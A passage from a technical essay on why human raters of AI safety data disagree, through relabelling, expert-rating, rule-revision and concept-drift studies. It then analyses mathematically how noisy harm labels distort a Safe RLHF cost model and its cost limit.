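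Judging the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, should add another kind of unclear item. Deleting a folder may be a disaster or exactly what the user wanted, and the rater may not know which. Caban's survey does not report how often people agree that an agent's action was harmful. Three of the four agent benchmarks he examined score results with one fixed rule, so there is no second rater to compare. The fourth uses an AI grader for part of its scoring, and nobody has published a comparison of that grader with people.

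### When a second look changes the label

Relabelling can correct mistakes, but it can also replace one contestable judgement with another. *Paved with True Intents* shows both. Six university students relabelled WildGuardMix prompts that an ensemble of classifiers had given a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Without seeing the original labels, the students changed 27.5% of them, 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose, than among ordinary ones (18.7% against 7.0%).

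Those last two figures are almost certainly shares of all prompts in each group, although the paper's wording suggests they are shares of the prompts originally labelled safe. About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, and 70% of 18.7 plus 30% of 7.0 gives the overall 15.2%.

The researchers conclude that disguise fools automated labellers more than it fools people, which would make many of the original labels mistakes. A training experiment gives this conclusion slight support. A classifier trained on the students' labels reached an average F1 score, which penalises both missed harms and false alarms, of 0.811 on held-out data, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the original labels for the same prompts.

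But the students also disagreed with one another on roughly 22% of prompts, as estimated from their kappa. A student and the original label differed on 27.5%. The original labels therefore matched a student's label only a little less often than another student's would have, so ordinary disagreement between raters is enough to explain most of the changes. The large gap between adversarial and ordinary prompts could also arise partly because people find disguised requests harder to judge.

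Trained experts can also disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and the researchers treat anything under 0.40 as poor.

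Raters agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Rater A gave a 4 to 170 responses, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. Random slips can't produce such a consistent difference. In interviews, Rater C explained that a high score required the response to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

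Jafari and colleagues call this a genuine disagreement about the role of AI in mental health, which averaging can't settle. They may be right, but an unclear rule could equally explain the boundaries score. If the rubric had said whether an explicit reminder is necessary, the two scores might have been closer, though the psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether the rule was wise. Rewriting rules between rounds is one way to find out whether a disagreement comes from unclear rules or different values.

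The low agreement scores on other factors also call for caution. An intraclass correlation falls when the items are alike, much as kappa falls when harm is rare. All 360 responses came from recent models, so they may have been similar. The harm ratings are hard to interpret too. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but it treats Rater C's average of 4.73 for severity of harm as a sign that Rater C saw more harm, when on that scale it would mean less.

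Raters in the study disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts, where ratings were on average 0.598 points from the group's mean, than about responses on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, where the average was 0.461. The researchers say that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, though their figure for reinforcing hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The models also ranked differently depending on the question. GPT-5's responses caused the least disagreement about harm and the most about boundaries, so disputes over safety may shift from one question to another as models change.

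These results limit what expert adjudication can prove. If experts agree with each other and reject a rater's label, the rater probably erred. If the experts split, choosing one to decide only determines which reading becomes official. Psychiatrists have long disagreed in this way even about real patients. In the field trials for the current American diagnostic manual, agreement between clinicians, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

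### How much does a rater's background explain?

If values cause disagreement, people with different lives and politics should label differently. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built *PluriHarms* to test this with prompts instead of model responses. They had a language model write eleven variants of each prompt in a safety benchmark, from harmless to plainly harmful. They chose 150 variants, mostly from the middle of the range, and had the same 100 people rate all of them from 0 to 100.

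Raters disagreed most at middle-to-high levels of intended harm, about 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which supports the argument that disputes fall between the clear extremes. One prompt that divided them asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

Prompt features, such as whether the prompt involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. Rater traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model also allowed for combinations of traits. Raters who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more tended to give higher harm ratings, while those who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation had no clear effect alone, although race, sexual orientation and politics slightly changed how strongly raters reacted to prompts about harm to children.

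The 2.3% figure can understate how much background matters, because it is a share of all variation, including the large differences between mild and alarming prompts, which no trait of a rater could explain. It also doesn't measure differences between people who share the same traits. Two liberal graduates of the same age can have very different ideas about edgy humour. Safety models predicted someone's ratings better after the researchers adapted them to that person. This is better evidence that people differ consistently, since adaptation wouldn't help if they differed only through random slips.

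A majority vote can erase such differences even when a minority is unanimous. Suppose a fifth of the rater pool always flags an output and everyone else flags it 10% of the time. A rater drawn at random then flags it 28% of the time, so a panel of three random raters votes "safe" about 81% of the time. *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant) found that real safety labels varied across combinations of demographic traits, and that the usual ways of merging the labels lost those differences without removing the contradictions in the data.

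### Do raters agree with themselves?

Few datasets contain the repeated labels that the re-rating test needs. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came close to running it. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 items from Anthropic's data, half of them from the harmlessness portion, in two formats. In one, students scored each response from 1 to 5, and in the other, they saw two responses and chose the better one or neither. Two students judged each item, and each student worked in both formats at different times.

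Two students made the same choice 59% of the time when they picked between responses, and 54% when the researchers inferred their preferences from scores. A single student's choices in the two formats matched 60% of the time, so students agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with each other. The difference is clearer after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.50 for self-agreement and about 0.40 between students. By the re-rating formula, lasting differences between the students were probably small. The formula may underestimate those differences, though, because changing the question can change a person's answer.

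The students also disagreed over mostly different items in the two formats. The overlap between the items they seriously disputed in each was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, when chance alone would give somewhat more than 0.1. If fixed views had caused most disputes, the same two people should have disagreed over largely the same items both times. An output that divides raters in one format may not divide them in another, which makes it harder to call an output borderline in itself. But the students were rating quality, and Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left the instructions open. Judgements of harm under written rules may be more consistent.

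Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, where the same person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real opinion to report. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 14 other cases the rater seemed to form an opinion on the spot, for example on whether a neutral answer about Kanye West was balanced or evasive. The 44 cases don't show how common this is, because the researchers selected cases in which people had contradicted themselves. Ratings of a reply to a greeting also reveal little about how people judge harm.

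The researchers used PluriHarms to test harm ratings. It has no exact repeats, so they looked for prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs they considered equivalent, the same rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29.2% of the time and by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers attribute such reversals to wording. But a person who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could easily take the second request for an ordinary engineering question, so lack of expertise would explain the reversal just as well.

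### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the PluriHarms raters who contradicted themselves most. This flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for about 28 of the 150 prompts (18.6%). The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the rest. The researchers argue that inconsistency pulls the labels towards leniency rather than adding random noise.

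The flips show that the choice of raters matters a great deal on borderline prompts, but not that the original verdicts were wrong. Someone who rates every prompt between 90 and 100 can't contradict themselves by more than 10 points, while someone who uses the whole scale can. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale, and filtering out inconsistent raters would then remove careful raters who make finer distinctions along with careless ones.

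Removing raters at random would also flip some verdicts. If a prompt splits the whole pool evenly, dropping half of 100 raters at random reverses the majority about a quarter of the time. The benchmark has many middling prompts, so some of the 28 flips could be due to chance. The systematic shift towards harm is harder to explain that way. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a model trained on the labels.

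In the same study, age, politics, personality and the other recorded traits predicted little about which raters would be inconsistent. A developer therefore can't use background to screen out inconsistent raters in advance, but could find them by including a few repeated items in each batch.

### Error or information?

Developers who treat disagreement as error collect several labels and average them, assuming that mistakes cancel out. This works when the mistakes are independent. If each rater has a 10% chance of mislabelling a clear case, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Averaging does not correct a mistake that most raters share, and when raters consistently hold different views, the average may match none of them. For example, averaging Rater A's 4 and Rater C's 2 gives 3, which neither psychiatrist would have chosen.

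Li et al. and Jafari et al. argue that developers shouldn't discard disagreement, because it is information about what people value. Ghafouri et al. accept that some disagreement reflects values, but object to assuming that every label does. Keeping every vote also keeps the careless ones. Richer statistical models could give each rater and each item its own error rate, but Ghafouri et al. argue that no single noise model correctly treats both meaningless labels and labels that depend on wording, because developers should discard the first kind and improve the questions behind the second.

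The evidence so far suggests that disagreement in ordinary crowd labels comes more from mistakes and unclear questions than from stable differences in values. People often contradict themselves, and they disagree about different items when the question changes. The strongest evidence for stable differences is the psychiatrists' ratings, but these come from only three people, and a clearer rubric might have removed the most striking gap. Values may still play a part, since hardly anyone has measured how often raters give the same item the same harm label twice under fixed written rules.

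That measurement would take little labeling in a late round of safety training. In the two-round example, the first rater flags 488 outputs in the late round and a second rater rejects 59% of those flags. If the first rater labeled the same 488 outputs again a few weeks later, nearly all of the 190 mistaken flags on plainly safe outputs would disappear, since the rater is unlikely to make the same mistake twice. What happens to the 200 flags on borderline outputs would depend on why raters disagree. If raters are simply unsure, the first rater would withdraw about half of them, bringing the total withdrawn to 59% of all flags, the same share the second rater rejects. If raters hold fixed views, the first rater would keep all 200 and withdraw only about 39% of all flags.

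## How do changing rules and changing raters alter the labels?

Developers can rewrite an unclear rule once they notice that raters interpret it in different ways. Labels collected after that should agree more, but labels from earlier rounds still reflect the old interpretations. Raters' standards can also change while the written rules stay the same.

### Disputes that became new rules

Goldzycher and colleagues kept an unusually clear record of how disputes between annotators led to revisions in their German hate speech project. After the first round, they traced many of the disagreements to three gaps in their instructions.

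One gap concerned migrants, because annotators weren't sure whether every migrant group counted as protected, including people from the United States or France. The revised rule protects only migrant groups with a history of marginalisation or discrimination in German-speaking countries. Another gap concerned entries that quoted hate speech without showing the author's view of it, which the label depends on. The researchers kept the definition and asked writers to hint at the author's stance. The remaining gap concerned calls for violence against nobody in particular. These now count as hate speech only if the wording suggests that the target is a marginalised group, even an unnamed one.

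The migrant rule can change an entry's label from hateful to harmless, and the rule on vague threats could change labels in either direction. The advice on quotations applies only to new texts, so old entries remain as ambiguous as before.

The revisions didn't end these disputes. In round three, the expert rejected 40 flags on newspaper sentences, mostly over protected groups and quoted hate, two questions the researchers had addressed after round one. The advice on quotations couldn't have helped, because it relied on writers adding a hint, and journalists had written these sentences for their own readers.

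In the English project, Vidgen and colleagues updated the guidelines after each round because annotators needed more detail. The changes they describe after round two, such as the ban on template sentences, concern how to write entries, not what counts as hate, so the earlier labels should still be valid. But the new guidance also stressed realism, and flagging an entry as unrealistic lowered the agreement score. This may have contributed to the fall in agreement in round three, even if nobody's view of hate had changed.

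### What a label means under detailed rules

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply a single view set out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own views, as in a survey.

They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

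| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines cut disagreement from 26% of pairs to 6%. A short definition made no real difference. People who had one disagreed about much the same posts as people giving their personal opinion, so they probably fell back on their own judgement. Each group flagged between about 17% and 21% of the posts, calculated backwards from the kappa formula. The guidelines therefore changed the overall flag rate very little, but they got raters to agree more on which posts to flag.

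When raters follow detailed rules, a "harmful" label means that the response breaks those rules, but when they are asked for their opinions, it means that the rater objects to the response. Detailed rules change the meaning of the label without changing what raters believe. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under detailed rules as a problem to fix, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. When raters give their own opinions, disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to learn about, but an agreement score can't separate real differences of opinion from carelessness.

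A developer who wants to enforce one policy needs prescriptive labels for its cost model. Such policies can be very long. Röttger and colleagues mention the 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

The experiment also complicates comparisons between rounds. A developer might start with a one-sentence definition of harm and write fuller rules after each round. Agreement could then rise even if the outputs were becoming harder to judge. The effect may differ in size for harm labels, since the experiment used short posts from a single collection. A long answer that mixes caution with detail is probably harder to write rules for.

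### Where better rules stop helping

Large developers now publish model specifications, or model specs, which set out rules for how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weak points in OpenAI's spec. They had language models write more than 400,000 requests that each set two values against each other, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice. Twelve models answered the requests, and the researchers picked out those on which the answers differed most.

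They then gave three of the twelve models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the complete spec and asked them to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied. All five answers failed on 1.1% of 1,000 randomly sampled requests, and on 5.1% of a sample of requests where the OpenAI models had behaved very differently from one another. Zhang and colleagues take such cases as signs of a fault in the spec, though five models from one developer could also share a flaw.

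The three judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of the 5,000 answers, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers, compared with about 52% expected by chance at those rates, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the spec, not oversights.

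Clearer wording in the rules would settle some of these disputes. One user asked how a bank assesses loan applications, and the model gave a simplified example. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the answer as educational, while o3 rejected it as financial advice without a disclaimer. In another case, a judge couldn't decide whether a disclaimer made an answer to a sensitive request safe enough. Raters disagree on the same question when a list of dangerous household chemicals comes with a warning. OpenAI could settle these cases by stating when a disclaimer is necessary and when it is sufficient.

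Other disputes come from conflicting principles. Under the spec, models should assume users have good intentions but also restrict risky information. If a request might come from a legitimate researcher, answering and refusing can each break one of these principles. Adding detail to the spec doesn't help until someone decides which principle takes priority. That decision can make the labels consistent, but raters who disagree with it will still think the labels are wrong.

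Rules can also determine an answer's label without determining how it ranks against other answers. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others just refused, but the judges rated every answer compliant. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the related point that unclear specs leave annotators and training algorithms a lot of discretion in ranking outputs. Cost models learn from rankings as well as labels, so a developer could resolve most disagreements about labels and still have many about rankings.

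Human raters would probably disagree less often about ordinary outputs than the kappa of 0.42 implies, since the researchers designed the requests to force a conflict. But red-teamers in late rounds also look for requests that are hard to judge under the rules.

### Old labels under new rules

Each revision conflicts with labels already collected. Before the migrant rule changed, an annotator in the German project could reasonably have labelled an insult against French migrants as hate speech or not, but under the new rule it was not hate speech.

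Suppose a developer combines two rounds of equal size, and a rule change reverses the label for 5% of the responses in each. If every rater follows the current rules perfectly, agreement within each round is 100%, so neither round's agreement score reveals the conflict between them. A cost model that sees only the text can't match more than 97.5% of the combined labels, because half the labels on the affected responses contradict the other half.

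A rule change that affects few outputs can also remove a large share of the flags. In the late round of the two-round example, a new rule treating every borderline output as safe would affect 4% of outputs but remove 41% of flags.

One remedy is to relabel the old data. In the German project, an expert recorded the target group of all 2,175 round-one entries and then adjusted the labels group by group. If the list of protected groups changes again, the researchers can update the labels without rereading the entries. However, the new labels depend on one expert's reading, and the researchers didn't test how much the relabelling improved their classifier. A developer who dropped one of the 14 harm categories in Safe RLHF could also update the labels without rereading the responses, but narrowing a category would mean reading them again. When the CourtGuard researchers applied a different policy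 to existing safety data, mostly borderline responses changed labels, so a developer with a limited budget could start with those.

Dropping the old data is cheaper, but results from the English project suggest that it can make classifiers perform worse. Vidgen and colleagues trained classifiers on different combinations of rounds and reported their average F1 scores out of 100. On round four's test set, a classifier trained only on round four scored 69.6, one trained on all the data scored 72.9, and one trained only on round two scored 74.9. On round one's test set, the round-four classifier scored 72.3 and the one trained on all the data scored 90.3.

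Adding the 11 older public datasets, collected under other people's rules, to the round-one data raised the score on round four's test set from 52.4 to 63.4 but lowered the score on round one's from 92.2 to 88.8. The researchers also tried keeping the old data but giving the new data more weight. A classifier trained with the round-two entries repeated 100 times scored about two points higher on the round-three test set than one trained without the repetition. These experiments didn't isolate the effect of the rule changes, and the older texts may have helped by adding variety. The results show that discarding data can lower scores, but not that contradictory labels are harmless.

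A developer could also give the cost model the version of the rules that each label followed. The model would then compute $C(y,x,v)$, where $v$ is the version or its full text, so different labels for the same response under different versions would no longer conflict. When training the policy, the developer would set $v$ to the current version. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models already take a written policy as input. The stress test is a reason for caution, since its three judges each had the full rules and still interpreted them differently. However, that evidence is indirect, because a cost model trained on labels from each version would also learn how raters had applied the rules.

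### Drift while the rules stay the same

New raters can change the data even when the rules stay the same. In round two of the English project, a classifier did well when the same annotators had contributed to both its training and test data. Its performance dropped substantially when Vidgen and colleagues tested it on entries from annotators held out of training. The annotators also wrote the texts, so the classifier may have learned their writing habits as much as their labelling standards.

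An individual rater's labels can also change. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) argues that a person may rate the same comment differently after a long time because their beliefs have changed, and that a model trained on the old labels will struggle to adapt without new ones. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined a dataset in which people sorted images into ten categories and identified 18 annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Some of them appeared to have stopped paying attention.

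Safety training may cause a more systematic drift in labels by making harmful outputs rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people widened a category as examples of it became less common. In their first study, 21 students judged 1,000 coloured dots as blue or not blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for some students, but for the others that share fell in steps after the 200th dot, reaching 6% from the 351st. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' judgments had hardly changed.

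Students widened their idea of blue as blue dots became rarer, even when the researchers warned them of the change or made it abrupt. In a study of 91 students, the researchers asked some to stay consistent, and gave others the same instruction plus an offer of $10 if they were among the five most consistent. The effect remained in both groups, though it was smaller in the group offered money. When blue dots became more common, students narrowed their idea of blue.

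The last of the seven studies is the closest to harm labelling. The researchers asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. For some students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and they began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. The students had no detailed criteria to apply, so the study doesn't show whether written rules would have prevented the change.

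A later paper, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), found that the direction of the shift depends on feedback. Its preregistered online experiment analysed data from 51 people who judged dots with and without being told whether each answer was right. As blue dots became rare, people widened what they counted as blue without feedback but narrowed it with feedback. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "no" more often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and so say "yes" less. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had already done the task with feedback didn't widen the category when the feedback stopped.

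The widening is also less reliable than the narrowing. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reviews three face-matching studies without feedback. One found a shift towards reporting more targets, one found a small shift and one found none. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found only a weak and statistically non-significant widening without feedback. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites research in which people widened their idea of body size for women but not for men.

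Safety raters usually get some feedback, but not on every answer. In Safe RLHF, the researchers re-checked at least 10% of each batch. *When experience does not promote expertise* points out that full feedback isn't possible in identity checks, because nobody would need the screener if the right answers were already known. The same is true of safety rating. Raters may also know that later models are safer, and several studies in the blast-cell review found that people report fewer targets when they know that targets are rare. It is therefore hard to predict whether raters in late rounds would become stricter or more lenient.

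Nobody seems to have published a test of this widening on labels of AI harm, though a small study could have escaped notice. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) reports a field observation from a related task. When a batch of online comments was especially toxic, raters searched for the few examples of qualities such as compassion, and agreement on those qualities was low. This resembles the widening, but a chance-corrected agreement score can also fall simply because a label is rare.

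Automated labelling might not solve the problem. Albrecht and Spektor trained a tiny neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare, and it erred in the opposite direction from the students. It found only 61% of the rare items, though nearly everything it put in that category belonged there. A large model judging outputs against written rules may behave differently.

Developers can check for drift by having raters label some items twice without telling them, but a small check can miss a large change. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether a figure of speech in research papers was annoying, and 80 items appeared twice. One annotator marked 5.6% of the first batch "annoying" and 10.0% of the second, which they labelled on a different day. Among the repeats, that annotator changed only two labels to "annoying" and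 none away from it, too few to establish a trend. One would expect a 4.4-point rise to add only three or four flags among 80 repeats. The other annotator changed seven labels, three in one direction and four in the other, with no overall drift.

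## What do disputed labels do to a cost model?

Annotators' mistakes, outdated rules, drifting standards and differences of opinion all reach the cost model as a label of harmful or safe, so the training loss treats them alike. Errors that are equally common in both labels shrink the scores towards zero, but errors that are more common in one label move the zero point. How much either effect matters depends on which responses are mislabelled and on the limit the developer sets for the average cost.

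### Random flips shrink the scores

Take a group of responses that the cost model cannot tell apart, and let $p$ be the share that raters label harmful. If the model gives all of them the score $C$, the classification term of its loss averages

$$\ell(C) = -p\ln\sigma(C) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-C)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(C) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(C) = p$, which gives

$$C = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

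This is the ideal score, the one a perfectly flexible model would reach with unlimited labels if the loss had no other term. It is 4.6 if raters flag 99% of the group, 0 if they flag half, and −4.6 if they flag 1%.

Now suppose that careful adjudication would call a share $h$ of the group harmful, and that each label flips with probability $f$. Raters then flag

$$p = h(1-f) + (1-h)f$$

With a flip rate of $f$, this share stays between $f$ and $1-f$, however clear the case. The absolute value of the ideal score therefore cannot exceed $\ln\frac{1-f}{f}$, which is 2.9 at a flip rate of 5%, 2.2 at 10% and 0.85 at 30%.

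| Share truly harmful | No flips | 5% flips | 10% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.77 | 2.11 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Safe responses have the same scores with a minus sign.

A flip rate of 10% is plausible. Two BeaverTails raters agreed on 81.68% of harm labels, and if every disagreement came from a random flip, the flip rate would be about 10%. Some of those disagreements were surely real differences in judgment, so the true rate is probably lower. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the flip rate was at most 4.4%.

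Random flips shrink an ideal cost model's scores toward zero, but they never change a score's sign as long as the flip rate is below 50%. A developer who only checks how often the model sorts responses correctly would therefore miss the shrinkage. The most extreme scores shrink most. With clean labels, a response that is 99% likely to be harmful scores 2.4 points higher than one that is 90% likely. With 10% flips, the gap falls to 0.6 points.

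### One-sided errors move the zero point

Raters may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Let $a$ be the chance that a rater flags a response that adjudication would call safe, and $b$ the chance that a rater misses one that it would call harmful. Then

$$p = a + (1-a-b)h$$

and the ideal score is zero where $p = 0.5$, which happens at

$$h_0 = \frac{0.5 - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With 5% false flags and 30% misses, $h_0$ is $0.45/0.65$, or about 69%. The cost model would give a negative score, meaning safe, to a group of responses that is two-thirds harmful. The scale is also lopsided, since the worst possible response scores +0.85 and the safest −2.94. With 30% false flags and 5% misses, $h_0$ is about 31%, and the scores run from −0.85 to +2.94.

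Misses on this scale are plausible for certain kinds of response. If many raters think a warning makes harmful instructions acceptable, contrary to the rules, they will miss most of the harmful answers that open with a warning.

The lopsided scale matters when the constraint is on average cost. Suppose every response is plainly harmful or plainly safe and the limit on average cost is zero, as in the first round of Safe RLHF. If both kinds of error are equally likely, the policy can meet the limit with up to half of its responses harmful, which is already a weak guarantee. If annotators flag 5% of safe responses and miss 30% of harmful ones, up to 78% can be harmful, because each safe response offsets more than three harmful ones. With the error rates swapped, at most 22% can be harmful.

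Only the labels set a cost model's zero point, so rankings cannot correct it. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use rankings and labels for separate purposes when they select recordings of simulated robots for training. They learn a safety score from comparisons of short clips, then use 200 yes-or-no labels to decide how high a recording must score to be selected. Their test has at most a 10% chance of approving a selection in which more than 25% of the recordings are unsafe.

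That guarantee relies on exact labels, which Haroon and Fleming took from the simulator's cost function. If people supplied the 200 labels, and they wrongly flagged 5% of safe recordings and missed 30% of unsafe ones, a selection with 31% unsafe recordings would get only about 25% "unsafe" labels.

### An average cost of −3

Shrinking the cost scores matters little when the limit is zero. If every score halves, an average below zero stays below zero, and the multiplier, the adjustable weight on cost, can settle at twice its old value to exert the same pressure. But Dai and colleagues lowered the limit to −3 in the second and third rounds, and the effect of that limit depends on the scale of the scores. If every score halves and the limit stays at −3, meeting it requires an average of −6 or lower on the old scale.

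With a flip rate of 5%, the lowest possible ideal score is −2.94, so a policy that wrote only flawless responses would still miss the limit by 0.06. The multiplier would therefore keep rising. Under the second round's settings, with a starting weight of 0.5 and a step size of 0.04, a shortfall of 0.06 would double the multiplier in roughly 450 updates, and a shortfall of 1 would double it in about 25. Each further doubling takes half as long as the last, because the multiplier's percentage growth per update is proportional to its current size.

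Policy training weights the reward by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, which gives helpfulness two-thirds of the weight. When $\lambda$ reaches 9, helpfulness gets a tenth, and the policy learns mostly from the cost model.

This illustration leaves out the ranking term, which can push scores further from zero. Consider two responses that raters each flag 5% of the time by mistake, and suppose raters also compare them. Setting the slopes of the full loss to zero gives these ideal scores:

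| How often raters rank the first as safer | First response | Second response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.94 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| 75% | −3.54 | −2.56 | −3.05 |
| 100% | −5.31 | −2.25 | −3.78 |

The ranking term leaves the average predicted chance of a flag at 5%, but lowers the chance for the safer response and raises it for the other. Because costs are on a logarithmic scale, the safer response's cost falls by more than the other's rises, so the average cost can drop below −3 even though neither response has become safer. This happens only if raters rank the pair consistently. In late rounds, most pairs may consist of two harmless responses that raters rank almost at random, and the average cost would then stay near −2.94.

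The penalty of $0.01\,C^2$ that Dai and colleagues added in the same two rounds pulls scores toward zero. If it applies in full to each response, the lowest ideal score under the classification term would be about −2.25 with 5% of labels flipped, and about −2.8 even with perfect labels. A cost model that reaches −3 must therefore do so because of the ranking term or imperfect fitting. A neural network can produce more extreme scores by memorising individual labels instead of learning the share of raters who flag a kind of response. It also has to score new responses that the policy writes during training, where nothing keeps its scores at the ideal value.

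Average costs near −3 occur in practice. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trained a small Llama model on Safe RLHF data and measured an average cost of −2.97 with the Safe RLHF method and −3.03 with their own. Flipping 5% of labels therefore need not make the limit unreachable, but the margin is thin, so a developer who carries a limit from one round to the next should check the costs that the new cost model assigns to responses everyone agrees are safe.

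### Slips on safe responses, splits on borderline ones

If half of all raters would call a response harmful, its ideal score is 0, which accurately predicts how raters will split. The disagreement has not shrunk the score, because the score was never more extreme. Nearly every rater would call a plainly safe response safe, but random label flips raise its score from about −4.6 to −2.9, which overstates the chance that a rater would call it harmful.

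In the late round of the two-round example, 1% of outputs are plainly harmful, 4% are borderline and 95% are plainly safe. The average ideal score is −3.66, which meets a limit of −3. If the share of borderline outputs doubles to 8% and the safe share shrinks to match, the average rises only to −3.50. If the share of borderline outputs instead stays at 4% and the slip rate rises from 2% to 5%, the average rises to −2.77 and breaks the limit. So a small rise in slips on the safe majority can decide whether the policy meets the constraint, while disputes over a few borderline outputs barely affect it.

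A score of 0 is correct only if the developer wants to predict raters' opinions. If the written rules clearly make a response harmful but half the raters misread them, the score is still 0, though a developer enforcing the rules would want a high positive score. The cost model can't distinguish a misread rule from a difference in values, because both produce the same mixture of labels.

Errors may also cluster on borderline cases without reflecting genuine disagreement. If raters never err on clear cases but flip 30% of the labels on borderline ones, the clear cases keep their full scores, while every borderline case scores between −0.85 and +0.85. The average cost barely changes, but the policy gets only a weak signal about which borderline responses the rules allow.

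### Close comparisons still carry information

Raters often disagree about which of two responses is worse when the two are nearly equal in harm. If the responses' scores differ by 0.5, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 38% of raters will pick the less harmful one as worse. These choices aren't errors, and the loss already allows for them, so a developer doesn't need to discard the comparison as noise.

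A close comparison is more informative about the size of the gap than a lopsided one. Fisher information measures how much a single observation narrows down an unknown quantity. For a Bradley-Terry comparison with gap $\Delta$, it equals $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which is largest when the gap is zero. If raters almost always choose the same response, the gap could be 4 or 6, and one more vote for the favourite would hardly help to tell which. The table shows roughly how many comparisons a developer needs to estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.5.

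| True gap | No slips | 10% of choices flipped at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 25 |
| 2 | 38 | 89 |
| 4 | 226 | 2,030 |

Random flips distort lopsided comparisons the most. With a cost gap of 4, only 2% of votes would go against the majority without flips, and a 10% flip rate adds far more than that. A few votes can still show a developer which response is worse, but the multiplier responds to the average cost, so the size of the gaps matters too.

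This argument assumes that raters' choices depend on the gap between the responses. If raters pick at random because they are bored, an even split gives no information about the responses.

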